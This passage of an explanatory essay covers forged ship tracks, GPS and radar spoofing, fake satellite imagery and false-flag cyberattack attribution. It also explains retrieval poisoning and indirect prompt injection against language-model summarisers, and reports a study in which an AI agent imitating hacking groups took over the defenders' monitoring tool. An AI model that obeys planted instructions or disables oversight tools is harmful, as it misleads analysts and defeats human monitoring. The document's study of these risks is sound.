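Some of the tracks were harmless, such as one that placed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships off the Irish coast while photographs and news reports showed them in port. Others would have been serious if true. Confirmed and suspected false tracks put 11 warships from NATO and allied countries in Russian territorial waters or in the disputed waters around Crimea. One of the suspected tracks took the American destroyer *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad.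 Two Russian warships also seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters, so the forger made Russia look aggressive as well as NATO.

The case of HMS *Defender* came closest to a real confrontation. On 18 and 19 June 2021, a live webcam showed the British destroyer docked in Odessa while a false track showed it travelling to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. On 23 June it did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. *Defender* was broadcasting its true position, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the claimed limit. Bergman argues that if it had not been broadcasting, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres. That is plausible, although a genuine track is also weaker evidence once people know that anyone can forge one.

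Ordinary faults also make ships appear in odd places. Bergman told Euronews (2021) that some units consistently send flipped coordinates, which makes ships appear to be in the Himalayas. By contrast, someone had taken care to make the naval tracks believable, mostly placing them near ports and in busy waters, where warships do tend to broadcast. Nobody has publicly established who did it.

Bergman could not establish how the false positions got into the data either, but shore stations appeared to receive them and satellites did not. One station in Gdynia, in Poland, supposedly received a signal from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away and far out of range. So someone probably inserted at least some of the messages into the data on its way to the tracking sites, without ever sending them by radio. Organisers of online sailing races had earlier added imaginary yachts to those sites by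 feeding them invented positions.

Who is deceived depends on where the false data enters. Software that reads commercial tracking data would have reported an American destroyer in Russian waters, while a Russian patrol boat using its own radar would have detected nothing. The 2021 tracks are good evidence that someone can put believable hostile movements into a widely used data feed. No public evidence shows that they caused a navy's warning system to raise an alarm.

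### Real ships in false places

A forger can also feed false signals to a ship's satellite-navigation receiver, which calculates the ship's position from faint signals sent by satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. A stronger transmitter nearby can drown out those signals (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Because the AIS unit takes its position from the receiver, a spoofed ship broadcasts a false position even though every device aboard is working as designed.

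This has happened on a large scale in the Gulf. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were exchanging strikes, GPS interference affected about 970 ships a day, as Schuler (2025) reports in *GPS Jamming in Strait of Hormuz Raises Maritime Safety Concerns*. *Update 007* (2025) from the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant shipping, cites reports of excessive interference from around the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The next wave began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* counted 655 affected ships and 1,735 events in the first days, with most events lasting three to four hours. About a week into the war, AFP's *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (2026) put the number of affected ships at about 1,000, or half the vessels in the area.

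By August the reports had fallen below their March peak, and UKMTO, the British office that collects incident reports from merchant ships, judged missiles and drones the greater concern in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026). In November JMIC (2026) reported that interference had increased again in the Gulf and was continuing in the Strait of Hormuz. By then shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). These counts show that the problem is widespread, but because they cover different areas and mix jamming with spoofing, they do not show how often a ship appeared at a convincing false location.

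Most of the ships' false positions were unconvincing. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*, the engineer Todd Humphreys describes ships that seemed to trace large circles, often on dry land, and suspects that circling is the default setting of cheap spoofing devices. An experienced crew recognises the pattern at once, but then doesn't know where the other ships are.

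Experts disagree about who was responsible. Humphreys was "quite certain" it was Iran. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that the most likely source was neighbouring countries trying to throw Iranian drones off course. If Faragher is right, much of the false shipping traffic was a by-product of air defence, and nobody was trying to make any particular ship look hostile.

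Faragher also mentions accusations, made over the years, that Iran has manipulated the navigation of chosen ships so that they strayed into its waters and could be captured. In such a case, a coastal radar would correctly report that the ship had entered Iranian waters. The mistake would be to infer that the captain meant to enter them, and no sensor on the shore could correct it.

The closest case to an induced false alarm in the Gulf came in November 2026, during an American blockade of Iran. US forces had already redirected nearly 150 merchant ships and disabled five, according to US Central Command figures that JMIC cited. Some tracking platforms then showed a large Iranian tanker called *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", sailing past the US forces. *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report on gCaptain, found that the ship had no permanent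 registration number and no earlier voyages. The tracking site MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was spoofed. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that satellite images showed no such ship, and that President Trump was threatening at about the same time to send blockade runners to "the bottom of the sea".

Analysts told Bloomberg that Tehran may have wanted to use the phantom ship to show how much trouble it could still cause. No one is reported to have fired at the phantom, and a warship sent to intercept it would have found open water. Faking a blockade runner where there is no ship is therefore a fairly safe provocation. Attaching the same identity to a real tanker nearby would be far more dangerous, because radar and cameras would confirm that a ship was there.

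### Ghost aircraft over Cuba

Radar can be deceived too, although it seems harder to forge than a position broadcast because it does not rely on what the target transmits. It sends out a pulse and measures the time t until the echo returns. The target's distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so each extra microsecond adds 150 metres. Someone who receives the pulse, waits, and sends back a copy can therefore make the radar show an object farther away than their transmitter. If the delay changes smoothly, the object appears to move.

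In the early 1960s the CIA fed false signals to Soviet-made radars in a programme called PALLADIUM. Eugene Poteat, the engineer whose team ran it, described it in *Engineering in the CIA* (1999). The agency was developing a fast, high-flying spy plane, the Oxcart, and needed to know how small an aircraft Soviet operators could detect. The team sent false echoes that imitated aircraft of different sizes, while the National Security Agency monitored Soviet communications to learn which ones the operators reported.

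Poteat dates one operation to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A US destroyer waited off Havana, out of sight of the Soviet radar, and generated a false radar target that looked like an American fighter approaching from Florida. A submarine surfaced to release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes, so that the team could learn the smallest object the missile radar could detect. The Americans expected the operators to switch on that radar to prepare to fire. Cuban fighters took off to intercept the intruder, and the team kept the false target just ahead of them. When one of the pilots radioed that he could see the aircraft and was about to shoot it down, the team switched the false target off.

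If the story is accurate, it is a real induced false alarm, though with people and ordinary electronics in place of AI. The Americans wanted the operators to report an intruder, and they did. The pilot's message is the most troubling detail, because a visual check should have shown that nothing was there. He presumably expected to see an aircraft where his controllers told him to look. Poteat wrote decades later, as a proud participant and partly to entertain, so the details deserve some caution.

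The deception also required the destroyer, the submarine and the ghost aircraft to stay in line with the Havana radar, because a false echo appears in the direction of its transmitter. A second radar farther along the coast would not have shown the same aircraft in the same place unless the team had deceived it separately. With a single radar, modern software would not necessarily do better than the operators did, because filtering out false tracks by speed and altitude does little against someone who gives the ghost a fighter's speed and altitude.

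Knowing that a signal might be forged didn't help the American government much in August 1964, when the destroyer *Maddox* reported a second attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, based on radar and sonar alone. Poteat's superior asked him whether someone could have spoofed the ship's radar the way his team had spoofed Soviet radars. Poteat asked about the weather, the boats' speed and other vessels nearby, but learned that he would get no further information. After an hour he decided he would have to take the radar operator's word. The next morning's newspapers carried President Johnson's order to bomb North Vietnam.

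Poteat later learned of thunderstorms and rough seas that night, and that the blips had never formed steady tracks towards the destroyers. This data would have settled the matter if it had reached him in time. He concluded that no boats had attacked, and historians now generally agree. No one had forged anything, but the query, which he later learned had come from the White House, is a rare recorded case of a government asking whether a warning was an induced false alarm before acting on it.

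### Pictures of attacks that did not happen

Forging an image requires no transmitter, and generative AI has made convincing forgeries cheap to produce. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated videos and pictures of the 2026 Iran war during its first two weeks, including explosions in Tel Aviv that never took place. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, also found old footage from elsewhere passed off as new. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* also describes fake drone footage and invented statements. Nearly all of this targeted the public rather than threat detectors.

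Satellite pictures matter more here because analysts and their software use them as evidence. Several were faked during the war. The OECD's *AI-Generated Satellite Images Used for Misinformation in Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that Iranian media circulated AI-generated images of destroyed American bases in Qatar. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Economist, describes a fabricated picture in the Tehran Times of a shattered radar dome at a US base in Bahrain. The two accounts may concern the same picture, in which case one has the wrong country. An AFP report in the Taipei Times (2026) covers another fake, which appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved the real ones away.

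AFP found a hidden watermark from Google's AI tools in that last image, and an analyst noticed that the coordinates printed on it were gibberish. A government trying to deceive another would probably avoid both mistakes. Viewers also have less practice with such images. DW's *Fact check* (2026) notes that people have become better at spotting doctored photographs of celebrities, but fake satellite imagery is a newer kind of deception.

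The best way to check a suspect image is to compare it with another picture of the same place. When images circulated of a burning passenger terminal at Niamey airport in Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help confirm that they were fake, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But outside analysts can lose access to such imagery. Planet Labs, a large commercial operator, withheld high-resolution pictures of the Middle East for two weeks during the war, Hvylya reports, so these analysts had less to compare a forgery with. States with their own satellites could still look, but states and companies that buy their imagery had fewer options.

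The fake satellite pictures of American bases show damage that an officer there can check for by walking outside. A fabricated image of missiles being fuelled on enemy territory would be much harder to disprove, because the victim can see that territory only through its own sensors and spies. A program that searches imagery for missile launchers would correctly detect the launcher in such a picture, even though the picture was fake. There is no public report that a military system ingested any of the 2026 fakes.

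Widespread forgery can also lead people to reject real evidence. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, people dismissed authentic photographs as fake, including one of a body in the rubble in Tehran, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. If the operators of a warning system learn to distrust pictures, they may raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks.

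### Text planted for a language model

Militaries increasingly use language models to summarise reports, and many of these tools retrieve documents before they answer. The software searches a collection for the passages that best match a question, adds them to the model's input, and prompts the model to base its answer on them. Someone who can add a document to the collection can therefore influence the answer without changing the model. This differs from data poisoning, which changes the model during training.

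Published tests have shown that planting false documents works against ordinary systems. A few documents in a very large collection can be enough if their wording closely matches the question, because the model relies mostly on what the search returns. Audits of public chatbots have also found them repeating false claims from websites that propagandists had set up. A model that accurately summarises a false document is working as its makers intended, and a more capable model may only produce a more fluent summary of the same false claims.

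Repetition makes this worse. Suppose an analyst asks whether a neighbouring army is moving towards the border, and someone has published the same invented report on five websites. The summary may cite five sources when there is only one. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes an older example from web search, in which a false story claimed that the United States was moving nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. Anyone who searched for "Romania nuclear weapons" to check it would have found the fake story first, with the denials further down and outnumbered.

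An attacker can also hide a command in a web page or document that a language model reads, perhaps where a human reader would not notice it. The model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may follow the command. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection and have demonstrated it repeatedly against commercial products. In principle, such a command could make a model's summary describe a routine exercise as preparation for an attack.

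A model asked to summarise a document should not follow instructions hidden in it. Doing so is a flaw in the model that better training can reduce, although developers have not eliminated it. Training cannot reduce the risk from an accurate summary of a false report. In this respect, hidden instructions are closer to adversarial inputs than to spoofing.

It is unclear how far this applies to military systems. Classified networks restrict who can add documents, and a planted web page will not reach a tool that reads only internal reports. But intelligence agencies collect public material, and an internal report may be based on a false article. No government has publicly described a false military warning that began with a language model reading planted text, though a human reader has made a similar error.

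### The false story that drew a nuclear warning

In December 2016 the website AWD News published an invented threat by Israel's defence minister. The headline quoted him as saying that if Pakistan sent ground troops to Syria, "we will destroy this country with a nuclear attack" (reproduced in TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*). Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter on 23 December. He wrote that Israel was threatening nuclear retaliation and added, "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too" (quoted by NDTV). Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that its minister had never made the statement.

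The forgery had a grammatical mistake in its headline. It also attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the defence ministry in May, as IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* points out. Anyone who looked up Israel's defence minister would have found Avigdor Lieberman. It is unclear whether the writer hoped to provoke Pakistan or just wanted readers.

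No AI was involved in this case, yet a clumsy article was enough to deceive a senior official of a nuclear-armed state. This suggests that more convincing AI-written prose would add fairly little. AI might even have helped the official, because a tool that compared the article with a list of current ministers would have caught the error in seconds.

AI would plausibly make a mistake like the 2016 one more likely by adding scale and speed, which that incident did not involve. A forger with a language model could publish a false story in many versions, on many sites, with supporting documents and pictures, so that someone who tried to check it would find apparent confirmation. Software that scans the news for threats could then show the story to an official as an alert with a score attached, without showing the odd-looking website it came from.

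The incident also went no further than words. Asif replied in a public post, and there is no public indication that Pakistan changed the readiness of its forces. Israel could deny the threat openly, and both sides had plenty of time. The case shows that a false report can reach a minister and lead to a nuclear warning in peacetime, but it is far from showing that a false report could lead to a launch.

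### Permitted ruses and prohibited perfidy

The law of war allows ruses, which mislead the enemy without breaking any legal rule. Camouflage and false intelligence are standard examples, as Opinio Juris' *The Use of False Acoustic Signatures by Submarines* (2025) explains. Perfidy exploits the enemy's respect for the law. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by making them believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, and then betraying that belief. A soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire, for example, commits perfidy.

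A navy at war that broadcasts a forged position to make its carrier appear 200 miles from its true location is using a ruse, because a false position does not claim legal protection for anyone. The same seems to be true if it invents a squadron heading for the enemy to set off an alarm. The ban on perfidy, the best-known legal limit on deception in war, concerns deception that makes victims lower their guard out of respect for the law. It therefore hardly applies to induced false alarms, which put victims on guard and are the kind of deception most likely to cause a mistaken attack.

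A state that made a real airliner look like a bomber so that its enemy would shoot it down would be arranging the deaths of civilians, and could hardly defend this as a ruse. International telecommunications law also prohibits harmful interference with satellite navigation, although Humphreys says that militaries have enough leeway to jam and spoof when they see a need. The rules on ruses and perfidy govern armed conflict, and NATO and Russia were not at war when someone forged the NATO tracks in 2021, so the forger could not have defended the act as a permitted ruse.

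It is harder to judge whether forging a neutral identity is lawful. On land, combatants may not use neutral flags or wear the enemy's uniform. Naval law has traditionally let a warship fly a false flag while it approaches or escapes, provided that it shows its own before attacking. A warship that broadcasts the AIS identity of a neutral freighter and then slips away has arguably done nothing new. If it kills an enemy crew while still broadcasting that identity, there is a strong case that it is committing perfidy. The enemy can see a crew lower a false flag, but an old AIS identity may remain on the enemy's tracking display after the ship has stopped sending it. Lawyers have not settled whether switching off the false broadcast before attacking is enough to comply with the law.

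Merchant ships forge identities too, usually to avoid sanctions. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* describes how the *Kingsway* evaded the authorities for more than four years by repeatedly changing its name, number, flag and paint and by sending false positions. UKMTO's August 2026 overview lists ships passing through Hormuz under false registrations in Senegal, Mali, Madagascar and Nicaragua. This is not perfidy, because nobody uses the disguise to attack, but it makes a neutral identity less useful to ships that really are neutral. In JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026), US forces warn that they may question, visit and search neutral vessels, and they ask crews to have signed and stamped papers ready.

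A country outside the war could also impersonate one side to make the other retaliate against that side. The perfidy rule offers little help here because it concerns what enemies do to each other, and the victim would first have to discover that a third party was involved.

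## Attributing an attack to the wrong actor

A state can impersonate another more easily on a computer network than at sea, because most of the evidence on a network is files and records that the attacker helped create. A false flag, an operation made to look like another actor's work, also avoids the hardest part of inducing a false alarm, which is persuading the victim that an attack took place.

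### A machine, a group, a state

Suppose a power company finds that someone has wiped its control-room computers, and it uses its logs to trace the commands to a server in Romania. Investigators can often identify the machine within hours. But the attacker may have rented the server under a false name or broken into it, and its owner may know nothing about the attack.

Security companies and intelligence agencies group intrusions that seem to come from the same attacker and give each cluster a label. Many labels begin with APT, for "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and patient team that usually works for a state. Each label is a hypothesis about the evidence, and because every company holds different evidence, their labels do not match. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) lists a dozen names for one Russian group, including Ember Bear, Cadet Blizzard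 and Nascent Ursa.

Whether a state is responsible for an attack is a legal and political judgement. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own officials and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A hacker may be a serving officer, a contractor or a criminal whom the police choose to ignore, and the traces on the victim's computers can look the same in all three cases.

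When a government is choosing how to respond to an attack, blaming the wrong country matters much more than blaming the wrong person. In 2024 US prosecutors charged five officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and a young civilian, Amin Stigal, over an attack on Ukraine known as WhisperGate. Adamov and Carlsson cite a later investigation by the news site The Insider, which found that it was Stigal's father who had carried out the GRU's campaigns. If so, the prosecutors charged the wrong man but were still right that Russia was responsible, so the mistake would make little difference to a government's response. Blaming North Korea for the attack would have made a great deal of difference.

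### What investigators compare

Programmers reuse their own work, so investigators look for familiar code. Adamov and Carlsson give the example of Agent.BTZ, a program that infected the US Department of Defense in 2008. Much of its code reappeared in Snake, which the group Turla used. Investigators also look at infrastructure, meaning the servers, internet addresses and domain names behind an attack. Sandworm, a GRU hacking group, reused some addresses and domains in several attacks, including one on Ukraine's power grid in 2015.

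An attacking group can change its address more easily than its habits, such as how it breaks in, which tools it prefers and how it moves between computers. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK that numbers these techniques and lists the groups that have used each one.

Timing and language can suggest where attackers are based. Investigators linked one group to the Chinese army partly because its working patterns matched Chinese military routines. In 2016 a supposed Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 released documents stolen from the US Democratic Party, and the files' metadata contained signs of a Russian-language computer and time zone. Motive and skill can also narrow the list of suspects. Few countries had both the reason and the skill to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme with Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. Intelligence agencies may also have an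 informant, an intercepted call or access to the attackers' computers.

Investigators combine these clues. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that someone had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, which many US government agencies used. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) describes how several companies traced the campaign to APT29, a group that works for Russia. The code resembled earlier APT29 programs. The intruders had stayed quiet for months and used stolen passwords, as APT29 tends to do, and they had chosen victims of interest to a foreign intelligence service.

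Any one of those clues could be a coincidence, but several that agree are persuasive. This reasoning holds only if the clues are independent, and a forger can plant several at once. Published reports on a group describe its code, servers and working hours so that defenders can recognise it, but the same details help anyone who wants to imitate it. Motive is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forger can pick a victim who already has an obvious enemy.

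### The opening ceremony in Pyeongchang

The best-documented false flag in a cyberattack began on 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. A program that researchers later named Olympic Destroyer started wiping the organisers' computers. The stadium's wireless network failed, the official website went down and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians worked through the night to restore the systems before the next day's events.

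Within weeks, companies that examined the program had published analyses linking it to three different countries. Some of the wiping code and file names resembled those of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Intezer, whose software compares fragments of code with a large library of known programs, reported links to Chinese groups. Cisco's researchers noticed similarities to NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments blamed on Russia, but warned that these clues were too weak to name a culprit. It is unclear whether the attackers also planted the fragments linked to Chinese groups or the match was a coincidence.

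The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a small record, known as the Rich header, to the software they build, listing which tools and versions were used. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program, which would be very unlikely by chance. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained features that only much newer tools produce, which showed that somebody had copied the old header into it.

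This turned the best evidence against North Korea into evidence of forgery, since no honest programmer has a reason to copy that record. The forgery was detectable because the attackers changed one part of the file but left another part that contradicted it.

Kaspersky's discovery did not identify the forger. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, came closer by studying malicious documents that the attackers had sent before the Games. He traced the servers behind them to a domain that hackers had used against American election systems in 2016, an operation that US prosecutors attributed to the GRU. Adamov and Carlsson also cite reused infrastructure as the mistake that exposed the attackers. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455, better known as Sandworm, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks.

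Russia had a motive, because the International Olympic Committee had barred its team from competing under the Russian flag over doping. North Korea was an odd suspect, since it had just sent athletes to the Games and its leader's sister to the ceremony. The false flag confused experts for some weeks but apparently had little other effect, and no government is known to have prepared a military response against North Korea. However, the known cases don't include any false flags that investigators failed to detect.

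### The steps that software performs

Researchers have tried for about a decade to automate parts of this work. *DeepAPT* (2017) introduced what it calls the first classifier for attributing malicious software (malware) to the nation behind it. The classifier learned from records of what each program did when researchers ran it in isolation. The paper's stated motivation was that using such malware might count as an act of war, so knowing which country was responsible could become critical.

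Language models now help with the first step in attributing an attack, finding it in a computer's activity logs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), the models explained real attacks fairly accurately but also flagged a lot of harmless activity. They seemed to give too much weight to unusual names and large bursts of activity. An intruder could easily produce both to draw attention to a planted clue, although the benchmark did not cover that.

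Other systems use the evidence to name the attacker. In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) gave language models a library of 2,199 published threat reports, then tested them on details from 30 newer reports, such as techniques, addresses and malware names. The best model for each task named the right group in 63% of cases and the right country in 87%. The test was generous, because the researchers counted a case as correct if any of three attempts was right. In two of the errors they describe, the model confused groups from the same country, such as APT28 and APT29, which both work for Russia.

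The 30 cases also came from reports in which human analysts had gathered the relevant evidence and named the culprit, so the model had to reach the same verdict from facts the analysts had selected. That is useful for an overworked team, but it is much easier than starting from a wiped hard disk. If the analysts blamed the wrong group, a model that relies on their reports will repeat their mistake.

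A safer design allows the software to leave an attack unattributed. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) describes a system with a separate classifier for each known group, which names a group only if the evidence is strong enough for one of the classifiers. In its hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups unknown to the system. It rejected 94% of those samples, and 92% of the names it did give were correct. This helps protect known groups from blame for an unknown group's attack, but it offers less protection when the attacker deliberately imitates one of them.

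AI agents now carry out some intrusions themselves, so investigators may also want to identify the model behind an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that make an intruder write a short text, such as a record of a change, before handing over fake passwords. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include. The researchers used these differences, along with any name the agent gave, to identify the right model among 15 about 90% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still provided useful evidence.

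Knowing which AI model an attacker used rarely identifies the attacker and could easily mislead a hurried investigator. Pasquini and colleagues mention an attacker whose exposed logs showed the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Anyone can download DeepSeek, so its use is poor evidence that an attack came from China.

### Borrowing a programmer's style

Source code has a style, much as prose does. One programmer writes "for" loops where another writes "while" loops, and software can learn to tell the two programmers apart. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, showed that the attribution methods of the time were easy to defeat. They took programs by 204 people in a coding competition and automatically rewrote them in small steps that changed the style but kept the function. After each step, their software checked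 the attribution method's scores and searched for further changes that would move the scores towards a wrong attribution.

Rewriting code to hide its author cut the accuracy of two leading attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. A second experiment tested imitation, which is more relevant to false flags. On average, 77% to 81% of the other programmers could imitate any given person well enough for the software to name that person as the author. In a study with 15 participants, people also found it hard to tell the rewritten code from the original.

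This was strong evidence against those methods, but the numbers make the test look closer to a real investigation than it was. The attackers could query the method as often as they liked and read its scores, which no intelligence agency would allow. The software always had to pick someone from a fixed list of 204 suspects. Investigators of real attacks usually have only the finished program, not its source code, although earlier research had found that some personal style survives compilation.

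Language models have since changed both how code is attributed and how its authorship is disguised. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, asked models whether the same person had written two pieces of code. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on ordinary Java code, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right at most 65.5% of the time on code that the researchers had disguised with the 2019 technique, or 70% after a warning that someone might have altered the samples.

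In half of the disguised pairs, one programmer's code imitated another's, so a model that answered "same author" made the error the forger wanted. Without the warning, the two models tested did so in only 3% to 26% of cases, depending on the model, the wording of the question and the forging technique. This is weak evidence that they resist framing, because they were reluctant to match anything. They answered "different authors" even for 44% to 88% of the pairs in which one person had written both pieces and disguised one of them. The forgers had also designed their changes to fool older software, and nobody in this experiment tried to fool GPT-4o itself.

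A deceiver could instead ask a language model to forge the style. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten code samples in various ways, which hid the true source in about a quarter of the attempts. Of the 80 rewritten samples they could run, only 8 both worked and escaped recognition. Both models are years old and current ones write far better code, so this is weak evidence about what models can do now. The study also tested only hiding the source of code, not imitating another programmer. For prose, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models given simple instructions and a few samples struggle to imitate a particular person's style, though some people are easier to imitate than others.

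*RoMA* (2025) reports that adversarial inputs cut the accuracy of one model for attributing finished malware from over 90% to below 2%, and proposes a training method that resists them. As in most of the image tests, the drop in accuracy includes every wrong answer, not only those that name the actor an attacker wants blamed.

### One model posing as five groups

Copying a style of code is only part of a false flag, because investigators also compare how the intruders behaved. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could imitate that behaviour. They instructed a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, to act as each of five known groups, based on their public ATT&CK profiles. In 20 trials, it attacked two practice networks while another AI agent defended them. The attacker compromised the simulated company network in all ten attempts but never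 took over the better-partitioned military one.

In the ten successful trials, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the model used appeared on the official list for the group it was imitating:

| Group imitated | Country | Techniques used | On the group's official list | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
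| Sandworm | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the model for the real groups, and that anyone with access to such a model can now mount a false-flag attack. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security software, including the smaller of the two defending models. They declare no competing interests, but the company would gain if customers believed that AI attackers had made older methods obsolete.

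The experiments did not test the claim about analysts, because nobody gave the evidence to a human analyst and asked who was responsible. The team measured how many computers the attacker took over, how its techniques compared with the official lists, and how soon the defending agent noticed.

The match figure is also a poor measure of disguise. Scanning a network, looking for services on it and guessing passwords are expected techniques of all five groups, so an intruder who did only these things would match all five perfectly without resembling any one in particular. The model had an assigned identity in every trial, so there is no figure for how well it would have matched without one.

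Other results in the study suggest that the model did not impersonate the groups successfully. It used at most about a third of the documented techniques that the practice networks allowed, and it began the same way whichever group it was playing. In eight of the ten successful trials it took over the defenders' own monitoring tool, which none of the five profiles includes. It did not break in with deceptive emails, write its own malware, encrypt its communications or cover its tracks, all of which analysts would expect from at least some of these groups. Balassone and colleagues write that the traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". They add that this still harms attribution, because if many attackers use the same AI agents, their intrusions will all look alike.

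That worry is reasonable, but it is different from the worry about forgery. If intrusions all look alike, a careful analyst will more often have to answer "unknown", and an analyst under pressure may rely on motive and blame the usual enemy. A forger needs the evidence to point to one particular country. The study makes the problem of similar-looking intrusions quite believable, but it gives only modest support to the possibility of forgery. That support comes mainly from traits that emerged late in the successful attacks, when the model stole passwords in ways typical of particular groups.

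### When a language model is the analyst

WhisperGate shows how hard attribution can be even when there is little doubt about the culprit's country. In January 2022, about six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers wiped Ukrainian government computers. They also defaced official websites with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish to suggest that Polish hackers were responsible. This false flag failed. The security companies that Adamov and Carlsson discuss all came to attribute the attack to the GRU, but they disagreed about which part of it was responsible. ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm with some uncertainty, and CrowdStrike noted similarities to Sandworm's earlier work, while Microsoft eventually named a separate group. The US indictment in 2024 supported Microsoft's attribution by naming GRU Unit 29155, also called Ember Bear.

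Adamov and Carlsson then gave the technical evidence to eight standard machine-learning classifiers. Five ranked Sandworm first, and three ranked Ember Bear first. One scored Sandworm at 94%, and another scored Ember Bear at 92%. A commander who received only one of these results would have had no reason to suspect that a similar program could score a different group about as high.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT for the five most likely culprits. It gave Sandworm 80%, APT29 70% and three others between 55% and 65%, and left out Ember Bear. These figures add up to 330%, so they cannot be the chances that each group was the one responsible. ChatGPT also treated Sandworm and APT28 as the same group, though they are separate GRU units. After the researchers gave it intelligence reports about Ember Bear, it ranked that group first, at 85%.

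Adamov and Carlsson take this as a sign that AI can solve the attribution problem if it has the right information. The added reports did lead the model to the right unit, and a human analyst would also have wanted to read them. But ChatGPT began its second answer by saying it now had information linking the data to Ember Bear, so the reports had more or less given it the answer. A fairer test would also have supplied reports about an innocent group, to see whether the model blamed that group instead. Without such a test, the result is equally consistent with a model that names whichever group it has just read about, which anyone able to plant documents in its collection could exploit.

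Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, even though nobody was trying to deceive the models. They gave three models 350 real attack reports, averaging about 3,000 words, and asked for basic facts such as the name of the group. The models found the right name in 87% to 89% of cases. Such reports often mention several groups, and the models sometimes picked one mentioned only for comparison. When given a group's name and description instead, the models correctly identified its home country 70% to 78% of the time.

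The models' answers varied somewhat when the same question was repeated ten times, but average scores moved by only a few percentage points. The confidence scores were a more serious problem, because GPT-4o's confidence in its answers about a group's country differed from its accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. Further training on examples widened the gap to 35. All three models date from 2024, and current ones probably read long reports much better.

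### Evidence that is harder to plant

Most of the research above concerns clues that attackers leave on their victims' machines and have plenty of opportunity to tamper with. Governments can also spy on the attackers themselves, and a false flag that copies somebody else's code does not change what that surveillance records. In 2014 the United States blamed North Korea for breaking into Sony Pictures, and many outside experts found the public evidence thin. The New York Times later reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years. Dutch newspapers reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had broken into the network of APT29 and watched its members through a security camera in their building.

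Secret sources also seem to have helped identify the attacker in the Olympic case. About two weeks after the opening ceremony, before Kaspersky had published its analysis of the forged header, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed the GRU and believed it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. The officials did not reveal how they knew, but they had apparently reached the right answer while outside experts were still arguing.

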